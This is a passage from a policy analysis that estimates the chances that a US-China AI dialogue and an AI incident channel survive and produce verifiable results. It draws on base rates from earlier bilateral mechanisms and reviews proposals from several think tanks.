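Trump's term ends in January 2029, within the first three years. The five-year figure already allows for an American inauguration because every five-year period includes one, but only about three-quarters of three-year periods include one.

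CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations. The estimate includes no separate deduction for these because most earlier dialogues faced similar disputes, and the starting figures already reflect them.

The sizes of the adjustments are judgements. Someone who expects a crisis over Taiwan by 2029 could reasonably take another 20 points off the three-year figure.

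### The channel's chances of survival

An incident channel has no regular meetings, so it can be judged by whether it has opened and whether both governments still maintain it. Earlier channels took from less than a year to several years to set up.

The two telephone lines and the satellite link each lasted at least five years. What happened to the cybercrime address, the only other earlier channel old enough to judge, is unclear. The bank-failure lists date only from 2024, so they are too new to judge.

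| Step | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the channel has opened | 65 | 80 | 85 |
| Chance that it is still maintained, if opened | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| **Chance that it is in place** | **62** | **64** | **64** |
| Plausible range | 40–80 | 40–80 | 35–80 |

The figure for the incident channel hardly changes over time because the channel becomes more likely to have opened but also more likely to be neglected. Its five-year figure is higher than the AI dialogue's because the channel would take little effort to maintain.

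But a channel can exist and still be useless in a crisis, as when China refused to take a call after the balloon incident. Halving the five-year figure to allow for this gives roughly a 30 percent chance (range 10 to 50 percent) that the channel is in place and that someone with authority would answer promptly during a serious dispute.

### The chance of a verified outcome

Nine of the ten mechanisms eventually delivered something under the loose test, but several took more than a decade. Only five clearly did so within five years: the climate, fentanyl and economic talks, the Comprehensive Dialogue and Phase One. The starting estimate for the AI dialogue is therefore 50 percent. Subtracting 15 points because exchanges of views and testing methods leave little public evidence gives about 35 percent, with a range of 15 to 60.

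A new rule requiring AI companies to report incidents would count as a result of the talks if it carried out a promise made in them. The understanding on military decisions would not, because nobody outside the two militaries could confirm that they had followed it.

Only the beef and fentanyl decisions clearly passed the strict test within five years, since the HFC limit took eight years to bind China. That suggests a base rate of 20 percent. But in both cases the US government asked for one specific decision that the Chinese government could make and publish, and no comparable request on AI has become public. Halving the rate to account for this difference gives about 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 30 percent.

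A verified outcome for the AI channel would be a real warning that both governments or an independent source confirmed. At most two of the five earlier channels, the satellite link and the defence telephone line, have good evidence of use, and the satellite evidence comes from a single audit. Counting the satellite link as half gives 1.5 out of five, or 30 percent. Multiplying this by the 85 percent chance that the AI channel opens within five years gives about a 25 percent chance of a verified outcome, with a range of 10 to 50 percent. Frequent AI incidents would create more occasions to use the channel, but some governments may prefer to keep warnings secret.

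### What analysts propose

In their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren argue for a standing channel with a narrow subject. The earlier cases support narrow promises more than they support separate narrow dialogues, which are easy to suspend. The two governments have instead attached AI to the trade talks, which should make a suspension less likely. But if the trade talks lapse under a new president, the AI dialogue could end with them, as the cybercrime talks ended when the Comprehensive Dialogue declined.

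The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, puts more weight on routine contact. Its paper *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The satellite link grew out of such contact, but China declined the call about the balloon despite 25 years of on-and-off military talks. Knowing their counterparts can help officials talk, but they still need permission to do so.

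The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States talk with China but sign nothing. The past cases lend this some support. None of the three strict deliveries began with a signed bilateral agreement, and China missed the purchase targets in Phase One, which both governments had signed. The advice suits the dialogue better than the channel, because officials using the channel need written procedures to know whom to contact and what to report. The two governments could agree on these without a treaty, much as the Treasury and China's central bank exchanged letters about bank failures.

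Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she did not expect major breakthroughs in November, but that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Officials can agree on small technical arrangements that serve both sides, as they did with the satellite link and the bank-failure lists. It is less certain that such arrangements lead to larger ones. The satellite link did not lead to restraint in the South China Sea, and the cybercrime address did not settle the dispute over trade secrets.

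Other analysts doubt that Beijing wants results. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says the summits served China's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The human rights dialogue supports this suspicion, but China's quick action on fentanyl after 2018 shows that its willingness to keep talking doesn't prove bad faith.

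The 2023 exchange on export controls did not weaken Washington's main chip rules, which is some evidence against the related fear that it will weaken its technology controls to keep Beijing in the talks.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks. The estimates above fit his view fairly well. By those estimates, the two governments will more likely than not still be talking in three years, but the talks are unlikely to have changed either country's AI policy in a way outsiders can verify.
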